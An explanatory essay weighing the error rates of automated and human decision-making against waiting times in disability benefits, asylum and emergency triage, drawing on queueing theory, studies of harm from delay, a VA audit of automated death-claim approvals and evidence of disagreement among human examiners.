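# Trading error rates against delay when automating high-stakes decisions

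## Waiting, wrong decisions and the ways machines are used

Governments and hospitals decide individual cases such as who receives a disability benefit, who may enter a country or stay there as a refugee, and which patient a doctor sees first. Automating these decisions means handing some or all of the work to software, which may follow rules that a programmer wrote or apply patterns learned from past cases. The main attraction is speed, because many of these institutions have large backlogs of undecided cases, and people come to harm while they wait. But software also makes mistakes, sometimes more often than staff and sometimes less. Anyone choosing between a slow process and a fast one therefore needs to know how many mistakes, and of what kind, a shorter wait is worth.

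Joan, a hypothetical claimant, is 54 and has cleaned hotel rooms for twenty years, but can no longer work because of a damaged spine. She is entitled to a disability benefit and applies for it in January. If her claim goes to an examiner, an official who reads medical records and applies the rules, it waits until August. The examiner approves it, but by then she has lost her flat. If software decides the claim, it refuses her in two days because it finds no scan of her spine, which the hospital filed under her maiden name. A person will probably correct this by the autumn if Joan appeals, but otherwise the refusal will stand.

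An examiner could just as easily have overlooked a scan that the software found, and Joan could have been paid within the week. The choice between an examiner and software depends on how often each is wrong, in which direction, and how long people wait for a decision.

### False denials, false grants and procedural errors

Joan's refusal is a false denial, which means refusing someone who was entitled to the benefit, status or care. A false grant is an approval of someone who was not entitled to it. A procedural error is a breach of the rules on how an office makes or explains a decision, and the outcome may still be correct. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that reviewers of SNAP, the American food benefit, count an unclear notice as an error even when the refusal was right.

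These mistakes are easy to confuse in official statistics. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* covers cases in which a state denied, terminated or suspended a household's benefits. In the 2023 fiscal year, 44.5% of these cases contained at least one error, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17%. Much of the rest was paperwork and timing. For instance, 15% of notices were not clear or specific enough, and 13% of the actions came late. Reading 44.5% as the share of wrongful refusals would overstate that share by a factor of more than two. Procedural errors still matter to the people affected, though. If Joan's letter does not mention the missing scan, she won't know what to send, and a mistake she could have corrected in a week becomes permanent.

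SNAP's better-known statistic is the payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments and which USDA put at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, points out that the rate does not include households that a state wrongly turned away. A state could in principle improve its headline figure by refusing doubtful applicants, and the damage would appear only in the other set of numbers. FRAC (2026) also reported in April that USDA began in 2022 to count certain paperwork deficiencies in otherwise accurate cases as errors, which raised some states' rates although households had received the correct amounts.

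A single accuracy figure, the share of all decisions that are right, can also hide which kinds of errors a process makes. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 700 are entitled. A lenient process refuses 20 of the 700 and approves 80 of the other 300. A strict process refuses 80 of the 700 and approves 20 of the other 300. Both decide 900 cases correctly, so both are 90% accurate. But the lenient process refuses under 3% of entitled people and the strict one over 11%, while the lenient process wrongly approves four times as many people.

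The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, gives a more extreme example. If 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message.

The choice of denominator can also mislead. The strict process wrongly refuses 80 people, who make up 11% of those entitled and 22% of the 360 refused. SNAP's 17% is a share of refusals and cut-offs, so it does not give an eligible household's chance of being wrongly refused or cut off.

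These calculations assume that somebody knows who was entitled. In practice, an assessor needs a reference decision, made carefully on the same case, to score the others against. The ICO warns that for some questions no firm truth is available, and that a high score may then mean only that the software agrees with the average of the people who labelled its test cases.

### Three uses of automation

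To weigh delay against error, it is enough to distinguish decision support, sorting a queue and automated decisions. Official lists of what software can do in a government office are longer. The one in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advice for Australian officials who prepare legislation, includes making a decision, recommending one, commenting on the law, summarising a file and matching data. Researchers have also classified systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement, a tradition described in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026).

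Decision support is software that gathers, summarises or recommends while a person decides. It can shorten the time an examiner spends reading a file and chasing documents. It can also add mistakes, because the examiner may accept a bad recommendation or, less visibly, miss something the software left out. If the summary of Joan's file omits her scan, the examiner may never open the file to look for it.

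Software that sorts a queue changes the order of cases but leaves every decision to a person, as in medical triage, where patients are sorted by urgency. Sorting can bring urgent cases forward, and the error it can add is ranking an urgent case too low. It does not by itself let the office decide more cases, so others wait longer. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) mathematically analyses strict ranking, in which an agency serves each category in full before starting the next. If a housing office has 100 places for 60 high-priority applicants, 80 medium and 60 low, everyone in the high group gets a place, each medium applicant has a 50% chance at one of the remaining 40, and the low group gets nothing. If ten more high-priority people apply, each medium applicant's chance drops to 37.5%, even though their own circumstances have not changed. In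 a queue for decisions, low-ranked cases are eventually decided, unless urgent ones keep arriving as fast as the office can clear them.

Sorting also includes flagging cases for extra checks. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, says such a flag "influences which cases receive scrutiny and which pass unnoticed". A person decides each case, but the software affects how closely that person examines it.

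An automated decision is one that software issues with no person involved in that case. It can eliminate the wait for an examiner, but it can also directly add false denials and false grants in large numbers. The Australian note lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. Some designs limit one kind of error. Under approve-only automation, software may approve a case but must pass every other case to a person (a referral), so it can make false grants but cannot itself refuse Joan.

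The line between decision support and automated decisions is less clear than the definitions suggest. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still a draft, limits the term to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects, whereas the Australian note also applies it to software that only writes a summary. Even under the British definition, a decision may count as solely automated when an official is involved. The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, reads the rules as depending on whether a person reviews the case and has discretion to change the result, rather than rubber-stamping it. The same test is sensible for counting errors, because an examiner who approves every recommendation after a glance adds some delay and catches very few mistakes.

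How a system is used also reveals little about how it works. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a system which "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, which an examiner would have to check in quite different ways.

### The stages of a case, and where the time goes

Benefits claims, visa applications and emergency department visits go through much the same stages. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, covers several of them. It recommends that people learn of a proposed decision in time to contest it, be able to submit evidence, receive reasons, and normally have access to a review.

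| Stage | Benefits | Immigration | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Claim form, identity check | Application, fee, fingerprints | Arrival at the desk or a doctor's letter |
| Evidence | Pay records, medical reports | Documents, interview, security checks | Symptoms, pulse, blood pressure |
| Decision | Entitled or not, and how much | Permission or refusal | Level of urgency |
| Notice | Letter with amount or reasons | Visa or refusal letter | Often only a place in the queue |
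| Appeal | Internal review, then a tribunal | Review or tribunal, where the law allows one | Reassessment if the patient gets worse |

Triage fits the scheme least well. It has no tribunal, and a mistake may cause harm within hours, so the only useful appeal is to have a nurse reassess the patient.

Most of the time a slow case takes is spent waiting. In American disability claims, a local office checks the non-medical requirements, a state agency assesses the medical condition, and the local office then issues the letter, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disability determination processing time*. The average claim took 238 days in the 2024 fiscal year, and staff completed about 246 determinations per work-year, according to figures in *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025), a release from the agency's inspector general. A work-year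 has roughly 250 working days, which suggests about one day of staff effort per case.

A pending case was probably waiting for an examiner or a document. There were 1.18 million pending determinations, more than half a year's output, so much of the delay must have come from the queue for examiners. The figures do not show how much of the rest was spent waiting for hospitals and doctors to send records. This matters for automation because software that decides in seconds would still have to wait if a hospital took six weeks to send them. It is hard to say how far the American pattern holds elsewhere. In *Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference, Graboyes and Selin (2023) found little systematic study of what causes delay across agencies.

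Speeding up one stage of a process can also move the delay to a later stage, which an office that measures only its own stage would record as a success. Britain's public spending auditor, the NAO, concluded in 2023 that efforts to speed up initial asylum decisions had created new backlogs in appeals (NAO, *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*). By the end of 2025, the queue for appeals (80,000) was larger than the queue for first decisions (49,000) (Migration Observatory, *The UK's asylum backlog*, 2026).

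### Two positions that are too simple

Rejecting any machine error, however long people have been waiting, would make sense only if the alternative were a process that made no mistakes and harmed nobody, and no office has one. Examiners also make false denials. During the seven months Joan waits for a decision, she is in the same position as someone whom software wrongly refused in January and who won on appeal in August, because both are entitled to payment and go without it. An office that keeps the slow process accepts that harm, even though no official signs a letter imposing it.

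Most people seem willing to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a faster decision. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked Americans to choose between a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a welfare claim and an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. On average, respondents would give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. In a British version, with a four-week wait as the baseline, the figure was 5 points.

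A faster process can be worse even if its average accuracy is the same. An office that switched from the lenient process above to the strict one could save months and keep its 90% accuracy, but quadruple its false denials. Average accuracy also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

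Automation also changes the pattern of mistakes. A hundred examiners will each overlook an occasional scan, more or less at random, while a program that cannot match a maiden name will fail every claimant in Joan's situation. A programmer who learns of the fault can fix it for everybody at once, which no manager can do with a hundred examiners. But discovering the fault depends on clear notices and on people who appeal.

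The survey suggests that people care about something besides speed and error counts. When the AI program was exactly as fast and as accurate as the public servant, British respondents still slightly preferred the human, with an average of 45.4 on a scale where 50 meant indifference. In both countries, welfare claimants were more averse to the AI than other people were, and non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept it. In a further American experiment, people chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about false rejections nearly as much as everyone else but gave speed only about half as much weight, though one might expect people waiting for a decision to care more about speed. The choices were hypothetical, and a claimant seven months into a wait might answer differently, but the results are still a reason not to assume that Joan shares the general public's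 average view of the trade-off.

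## What waiting costs and how much of it automation can remove

Joan's case is invented, so it is easy to blame the wait for the loss of her flat. It is much harder to show from real records that waiting caused harm, because people who wait a long time differ from people who don't. Offices tend to decide simple files quickly, and hospitals see the sickest patients first, so directly comparing short and long waits can be misleading. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer. The extra risk disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups.

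### Deaths and bankruptcies among people waiting

*Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that applicants refused disability benefits filed roughly 9 million appeals between the 2008 and 2019 fiscal years, and that 109,725 of these applicants died before getting a final decision. About 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019.

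These figures don't show how many deaths and bankruptcies waiting caused. GAO had no information on why anyone died, and many people who claim disability benefits are seriously ill. In 2017, applicants waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, but at only a quarter of the rate of recently approved applicants. The agency's actuaries explain that the rate was lower among those waiting because the agency approves people with terminal illnesses early, and only about half of those who reach a hearing turn out to qualify.

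Among appellants who claimed in 2011, when the median wait was 572 days, 1.04% died before a decision, compared with 1.57% of those who claimed in 2015, when the median wait was 839 days. The later group waited 47% longer and the share who died was 51% higher. This is close to what we would expect if waiting had no effect on health, because a longer wait gives people more time in which to die of any cause. The annual death rate also rose, from 0.52% in 2011 to 0.72% in 2018, but GAO did not adjust it for the rising age of applicants.

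The bankruptcy figure has the same weakness. In the same years, about 45,000 people went bankrupt before claiming and 90,000 after their final decision, so financial trouble was common at every stage. GAO did not try to estimate how many of the 48,000 would have avoided bankruptcy with a quicker answer.

### Lost work

Researchers can better isolate the effect of waiting when chance decides who waits. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2015) used the fact that American disability offices assign claims to examiners more or less at random, and that some examiners are habitually slower than others. Claimants with slow examiners should have been much like those with fast ones, so a later difference in employment between the two groups could be attributed to the examiners. The researchers also separated the effect of the delay from the effect of receiving benefits,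 which itself discourages work.

An extra 2.1 months of initial processing lowered the share of applicants who later did substantial paid work by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%. It lowered applicants' annual earnings by $178, or 5.1%. The absolute numbers are small because only about one applicant in ten went back to that much work. A plausible reason is that applicants put their claims at risk if they earn more than a monthly limit, which was $1,260 in 2020 for people who were not blind, and the longer they stay out of work, the harder it may be to return. This would not affect Joan, who cannot work at all, but it could substantially reduce the earnings of somebody whose back recovered or whose claim failed.

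In the asylum studies, waiting times varied by chance for a different reason. Swiss caseworkers tended to let claims from one country pile up and then decide them in a batch, so a person who applied just after a batch went through could wait far longer than one who applied just before. *When lives are put on hold* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence, 2016) used this variation to compare otherwise similar refugees who applied between 1994 and 2004, and found that one more year of waiting reduced later employment by 4 to 5 percentage points. That is a large loss for a group in which, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold*, only about 21% had jobs and the average wait was 665 days. The effect was similar for men and women and across ages and origins, which the researchers took as a sign that waiting discourages people.

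Danish evidence suggests a duller explanation. Hvidtfeldt, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time*, applied much the same method to 14,528 refugees and found a loss of 3.2 points per year of waiting. But asylum seekers in Denmark could not take jobs for most of the period, so someone who waited an extra year also started looking for work a year later. Employment rose by about 3.6 points with each year after refugees received their permits, which is enough to account for the whole loss. Counted from the date of the permit, those who had waited longer did no worse. (The researchers stop short of a strong causal claim, because they could not rule out hidden differences between long and short waiters.)

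Sweden looks similar. Processing times more than doubled within months in 2014 as asylum applications rose. *Limbo or Leverage* (Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist, 2022) compared people who applied slightly earlier with people who applied slightly later. Each extra month of waiting cut earnings over the first four years by 2.3%, but the same length of time after their decisions, people who had waited longer earned more. The study found no rise in hospital stays or in prescriptions for mental illness. Sweden let most asylum seekers work and offered some language teaching, so these results may not carry over to harsher systems.

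A year of lost earnings is a loss whether waiting damages people or only postpones their working lives, but the distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. If the harm comes from barring applicants from work, a government can remove much of it by letting them work, without deciding cases faster. In Germany, Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2017) found that refugees who had to stay out of the labour market for seven extra months had employment rates about 20 percentage points lower five years later, and that the gap took up to ten years to close. That effect is far larger than starting work seven months late would explain.

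Asylum seekers in the United States can apply for work permits while their cases are pending. The newest estimate of what waiting for a permit does to them comes from *Work Authorization Delays and Economic Integration of Asylum Seekers* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Bucheli, 2026). Each additional week lowers employment by 1.4 points and annual income by about $1,300, according to the paper, and the effects fade after the first decade. I trust the direction of these effects more than their size.

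The survey behind it does not record who is an asylum seeker, so the researchers had to infer this from details such as country of origin and year of arrival. Their separate estimates for women and men are also both around 4 points or more, well above their combined estimate.

Governments can estimate the monetary value of such effects. *Shorter asylum procedures reduce unemployment* (2016) reports the Swiss researchers' rough calculation that a wait 66 days shorter would save over 5 million francs through lower spending on social benefits and higher tax revenue.

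### Hours in an emergency department, weeks before cancer treatment

Studies of medical delay measure it in hours or weeks, and the outcome they track is often death. In *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) followed 6.7 million people who visited major emergency departments and did not need immediate treatment. Compared with patients who spent two hours there, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.1 times as high after three hours, 1.6 times after six and 2.1 times after twelve. ONS adjusted for age, existing illnesses and many other factors, but it had no data on overcrowding and says it cannot be certain that the delay causes the deaths.

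*Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (2022) did account for crowding. Among 5.2 million patients admitted to English hospitals, it found one extra death for every 82 who were transferred to a ward later than six to eight hours after arrival. Estimates like this are the basis for articles such as the BBC's *Long A&E wait times lead to more than 250 needless deaths*, in which a commentator concedes that the dead "are not identifiable people". GAO's figures, by contrast, count identifiable people who died, but nobody knows whether the wait killed any of them.

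The best causal evidence comes from a waiting-time target in English emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, and managers who missed the target risked dismissal, as NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* describes. Departures bunched just before the four-hour mark, and Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used that bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. They found that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively, which could itself have saved lives, but the researchers' analysis of severity and crowding suggests that the shorter wait was responsible. Still, a 14% fall is large for a 21-minute reduction, given that the odds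 in the ONS figures change little between two hours and three.

The effect of treatment delay on cancer survival depends on the tumour. *Effekt von Behandlungsverzögerungen auf die Mortalität von Krebserkrankungen* summarises a review by Hanna and colleagues that pooled 34 studies with 1.27 million patients and found 6% to 8% higher mortality for every four weeks' delay to surgery. Across 20 studies, *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* found that the risk of death was 12% higher after a four-week delay and 39% higher after twelve weeks, although the result for deaths from the cancer itself was not statistically significant. But *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* found practically no difference in survival at four, eight or twelve weeks across 15 studies.

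Waiting may still harm lung cancer patients. If doctors treat the most advanced tumours first, the patients who wait least will also have the worst prospects, which could hide the harm. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Further assessment of structural and social determinant of health effects* cites one in oesophageal cancer, where patients assigned to treatment after 10 to 12 weeks had worse survival than those assigned to 4 to 6 weeks.

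### What back pay repairs

Some of the harm comes only from money arriving late. If Joan is entitled to $1,500 a month and the office approves her in August, back pay for seven months comes to $10,500. That settles her debts to a patient landlord or a relative, apart from any interest. It does not get her flat back if the landlord has let it to somebody else, or undo a bankruptcy. When an American applicant dies, relatives can sometimes continue the appeal and collect the arrears, but the applicant never receives the money.

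Back pay does not help people whose claims fail. About half of the appeals that GAO followed to a conclusion ended without an award, and those applicants may have kept their earnings low for a year or two for a benefit they never received. Refugees get no back pay for the wages they could have earned while waiting, and no later payment makes up for a missed chance to operate on a patient. Treating delay as a late payment with interest therefore understates the harm, most of all in medicine.

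### When a longer wait helps

Some evidence does not exist on the day a person applies. American disability law requires a condition that has lasted or is expected to last at least a year, or that is likely to end in death. Three weeks after an injury, an examiner has to predict whether it will last that long, but eight months later the examiner has much more evidence. Danish officials sometimes put whole groups of asylum cases on hold for a similar reason. They did so after the fall of the Taliban in 2001, when they did not know whether Afghans could return safely. A program that decided those claims within minutes would have been guessing. Extra time is only useful if something is going to change, though, and leaving a file unopened while its medical records go out of date does not improve the decision.

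Applicants can also benefit from waiting. In the United States an asylum seeker can request a work permit 150 days after applying and receive it after 180. If the claim then fails and there is no appeal, the permit ends within 30 days. A faster system therefore takes months of legal employment away from someone with a weak claim. Whether that loss counts as a harm depends on whose welfare the office is meant to consider. The shorter wait may also affect how many people apply, as Åslund and colleagues point out, and the length of the queue depends on that number.

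### From a backlog to a waiting time

Under Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average number of cases in a system equals the rate at which cases pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. An office with 120,000 pending cases that completes 20,000 a month therefore has an average wait of six months (120,000 ÷ 20,000). The law holds for long-run averages when about as many cases arrive as leave. It does not depend on the order in which staff take the cases, so moving urgent files forward can change who waits without changing the average wait.

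Suppose software reduces the staff time per case by 10%. The same staff can now complete about 22,200 cases a month. If 20,000 still arrive each month, the backlog shrinks by 2,200 a month and takes 27 months to halve. A new case would then wait a little under three months. But Joan's wait would hardly change if she applied in the month the software arrived.

The share of cases that software handles is a poor guide to the time it saves. If software decides the simplest 30% of claims, and those used to take examiners half as long as the average claim, it frees 15% of their time and leaves them with the slower claims.

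### Why small savings sometimes matter a great deal

Queues form even in an office that can keep up, because cases arrive irregularly. Suppose one examiner needs an average of one day per case and is busy 95% of the time. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is the average handling time divided by the share of time the examiner is idle. That is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 days, of which the case spends an average of 19 waiting.

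If the handling time is cut by 10%, to 0.9 days, the examiner is busy 85.5% of the time and the average delay falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.145, or about 6.2 days. The cut removes 69% of the delay because an examiner with about three times as much spare time recovers much faster from a busy week. At a load of 50%, the same cut would only reduce the average from 2 days to about 1.6.

These figures don't apply directly to a national agency. If a hundred examiners shared one queue at 95% load, the average case would wait only about a tenth of a day, because an examiner would nearly always be about to become free. A backlog of many months in a large office usually means that cases arrived faster than the office could decide them for a sustained period. Median waits for American disability appellants rose from 561 days for claims filed in 2010 to 839 for those filed in 2015, after the recession had brought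 in more claims. Software can reduce such a backlog only if it raises output above the number of new cases. If 21,000 cases arrive each month and staff can decide 20,000, the backlog keeps growing, and a 10% saving in staff time is enough to make it shrink.

All of this assumes that the saving comes at the bottleneck, the step with the least capacity relative to its work. Suppose clerks can register 30,000 claims a month while examiners can decide 20,000. Software that doubles the clerks' capacity shortens nothing. Each claim joins the examiners' queue slightly earlier, waits there slightly longer, and gets its decision on the same day as before. (The office could retrain the clerks as examiners, but then the extra examiners shorten the wait.)

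In the American appeals system, the bottleneck was the hearing before a judge. The median wait for a hearing rose from 396 days in 2011 to 687 in 2016, while the median wait for the first stage of appeal, a review by another examiner, stayed at around 110 to 120 days throughout the period GAO studied. A program that made this review instantaneous would have moved people into the judges' queue about four months sooner, but while the judges were overloaded, most of those people would have spent the four months waiting there instead.

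### Wrong decisions come back

Each false denial can create a second case. If software refuses Joan because of the missing scan, she may appeal or apply again, and somebody then has to reopen her file. People may also return after a correct refusal, because their health has got worse or because an unclear letter prompted them to appeal. The 9 million appeals in GAO's data came from 7.9 million people, partly because some of them had claimed more than once.

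The single-examiner example shows how quickly this can use up a saving. The table assumes that no decisions came back before the software arrived, and that a returning case goes to the same examiner and takes as long as a new one. The times include every pass.

| Process | Examiner's load | Average time to a final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one day per case | 95% | 20 days |
| 10% faster, no decisions return | 85.5% | 6.2 days |
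| 10% faster, 5% return | 90% | 9.5 days |
| 10% faster, 10% return | 95% | 20 days |
| 10% faster, 12% return | 97% | 36 days |

When 10% of decisions return, the software's benefit is gone, and at 12% people wait nearly twice as long as they did before the office bought it. Real offices already have some returning cases, so the benefit depends on how many the new process adds.

Appeals usually go to different staff, who may take much longer over each one, and the queue then grows at the tribunal, as it did with British asylum claims. Decided cases can also come back all at once. In Denmark, when the refugee appeal board ruled on a point of principle, officials regularly reopened whole batches of cases. A court that found a fault in a program could similarly cause every claim the program had refused to be reopened.

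False grants put much less pressure on the queue, because people wrongly approved have no reason to appeal. False denials also put little pressure on it when the people denied give up. If Joan doesn't appeal her refusal, the office's backlog is one case shorter and its waiting-time figures improve.

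## Measuring errors by people and by machines

An office can calculate its waiting times from its own records, but those records list the refusal of Joan's claim as an ordinary completed case. Somebody has to decide her claim again to find out that the refusal was wrong. Finding out whether software makes that mistake more often than examiners do requires deciding many claims again, under conditions that are fair to both.

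### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing the software's error rate with the staff's is usually unfair, because the two handle different cases. Under approve-only automation, the software handles the straightforward claims and examiners get the rest, so examiners could easily have the higher error rate even if they were better at every type of claim. A fair test gives both the same cases. The examiners also should not know what the software decided, because otherwise some may go along with it.

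Somebody then has to make a reference decision on each case, with more time than an ordinary examiner has and the power to send for missing documents. Scoring the software against the examiners' decisions instead would count an examiner's mistake as the software's if the examiner overlooked a scan that the software found.

The reviewer who makes the reference decision also has to know whether to judge the case by the facts or by the file. Refusing Joan was wrong on the facts, but an examiner who saw a file with no scan in it might have refused her too. An office that wants to know how many people it is harming should score decisions against the facts. To find out whether to repair the program or the hospital's filing, it also has to score them against the file.

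In the early 1980s, for *The Bellmon Report*, two units of the US Social Security Administration re-decided 3,600 disability appeals that judges had recently decided. Both used the same files as the judges, and neither knew what the judge or the other unit had concluded. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, the body above the judges, allowed 48% under the same rules. The other unit applied the rules for first decisions, which differed in places, and allowed 13%. A program that approved 15% of these claims could look about right or far too harsh, depending on which unit's decisions it was compared with.

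### A defect in every decision

In 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs began phasing in software that decides claims from the families of veterans who died because of their military service. The program reads the death certificate and the claim form and applies fixed rules. If a claim passes, the program approves a monthly payment and writes the letter without staff involvement. Every other claim goes to staff, so this is approve-only automation.

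The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 approvals from September 2023 to August 2024. The reviewers drew one random sample of 80 from deaths involving high blood pressure, where early testing had suggested a higher risk of mistakes, and another 80 from all remaining deaths. Blood pressure cases were half the combined sample but only about 12% of the approvals, so the reviewers weighted the results to represent all the approvals.

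| Defect | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence as required | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The first four rows concern how the software recorded and explained its decisions. The inspector general classed the incomplete evidence lists and the missing findings as legal errors because federal law requires the department to tell survivors about the evidence and the findings. The other two defects were procedural because they breached only the department's manual. Most decisions mentioned only the death certificate and left out other evidence, such as the documents that proved a marriage. The evidence supported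 the approval in most cases, but some of these defects could still hurt a survivor later. Favourable findings bind the officials who handle any future review, and a survivor who never learns of them cannot rely on them.

Some of the nine wrong payments were false grants. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes a veteran who died of hypertension. The department would have needed a medical opinion to link the death to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. But the category also includes wrong start dates and failures to add money for a caregiver, which leave an entitled survivor with too little.

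WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) uses the share of approvals with any legal or procedural defect, roughly 8,000 out of 8,100. "Ruined" is a poor description, because most of these survivors received the money they were due. From the same 160 files, the inspector general reported wrong payments in "at least 2 percent" of approvals. This was a cautious minimum, chosen because the sample contained only nine wrong payments, so it would be too generous to call the software 98% right. The reviewers' best estimate was 418 wrong payments, or about 5%, with a 90% confidence interval from 124 to 713, or 1.5% to 8.8%. The published $2.7 million in improper payments is also a minimum, and the best estimate was $6.7 million. The fairest short description is that the software paid about 95% of these survivors correctly but gave nearly all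 of them poor explanations.

The department ran quality checks on the software, but its checklist was looser than the one it used for staff. Reviewers of staff decisions had to check whether the summary of evidence was complete and whether the official had researched the claim properly. For automated decisions, they checked whether the program had read the documents correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. A program that followed a bad rule about letters would pass. An analyst reported in April 2020 that decisions listed only the death certificate. The office in charge closed the report the same month, reasoning that the letter and the decision together listed enough evidence.

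In its reply, the benefits administration said that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and that only its procedural guidance needed changes. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings, and it questioned how the reviewers had treated the blood pressure cases. VA OIG answered that the agency's own quality staff had agreed that the errors were errors. The agency promised a stricter checklist but said it would never match the one for staff, which is meant to catch variation between people that software does not have. In July 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation on the checklist, but the one on fixing the decisions stayed open.

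We can't tell from the review whether staff would have done better, because the inspector general did not apply the same test to staff decisions on the same kind of claim. Officials said that staff often skipped the long explanation too, so staff might have done just as badly on at least that point. In March 2025 the department abolished that requirement for everybody, so a defect found in 159 of 160 decisions no longer counted as one, without any change to the software.

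According to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*, another review of the same department found that staff mishandled about 9,300 of 27,100 cases in 2024, or 34%. This figure isn't comparable with the 98% or the 5%, because the cases concerned cuts to disability pay and the mistakes included failures to give advance notice.

A review of approvals also cannot find false denials. Claims that the program could not approve went to staff, and the sample included none of them. Staff may have wrongly refused some of these survivors, and the others waited longer than they would have if the program had approved their claims.

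The department's software for burial benefits could refuse claims, and the inspector general found that it wrongly refused some. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* estimated from 150 claims that the program handled 90% of burial allowances correctly but mishandled 79% of claims for the cost of transporting a veteran's remains. It often refused transport claims that it should have passed to a person. About 2,000 claims, 16% of the total, ended in an underpayment.

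### How often people disagree

Even without reference decisions, researchers can calculate a minimum human error rate by giving the same cases to several people. If a case has one right answer and two officials disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, so two officials who disagree on 30% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 15%. In the 1982 disability study, the Appeals Council and the judges were supposed to apply the same rules, but the Council refused 37% of the claims that judges had allowed and allowed 21% of those that judges had refused. The two groups therefore disagreed on about 31% of all the cases, which implies an average error rate of at least 16%.

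For GAO's *The Social Security Administration Should Provide More Management and Leadership* (1976), auditors had ten state agencies decide the same 221 disability claims. All ten agreed on 48 of them, or 22%. Unanimity can be this rare even when each agency usually gives the same answer as the others. If each independently gave the usual answer 86% of the time, all ten would give it on about 22% of claims (0.86¹⁰). The agencies could also answer that they needed more documents, which they did for between 18% and 50% of claims, and the auditors had not picked the claims at random. Still, an agency that reached an unusual conclusion on one claim in seven would be making a lot of mistakes.

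Later studies used much larger samples. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, examined about two million American disability claims that offices had assigned to examiners more or less in rotation. They estimated that for 23% of applicants, whether they received benefits depended on which examiner they got, even after all appeals. GAO estimated in 2017 that a typical claimant's chance of success on appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

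Medical experts disagree too, even when they watch the same interview. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019), four Swiss psychiatrists independently estimated how much work each claimant could still do, from 0% to 100%. In 61.6% of comparisons, two psychiatrists came within 25 points of each other. In a second study with more intensive training, the figure was 73.6%. Three quarters of the lawyers, judges and insurers in an earlier survey said they would tolerate a gap of at most 20 points. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same data and finds disagreement in both the final judgement and the ratings behind it. Agreement on the claimants' limitations was low to fair, and where psychiatrists gave identical overall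 scores for limitations, their estimates of working capacity ranged from 5% to 100%.

The widest gaps come from asylum courts. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In the latest figures, San Francisco's most generous judge granted 97.1% of claims and its strictest 4.8%, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a research project that compiles American court records.

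These judges decided different cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains that they can still be compared if the court assigns cases at random, because judges with enough cases will then have an equivalent mix, and the merits of the cases cannot explain the gap. In practice, some judges hear more detained applicants or more people from particular countries, so part of the gap is legitimate. Comparing the extremes also exaggerates the difference between two ordinary judges.

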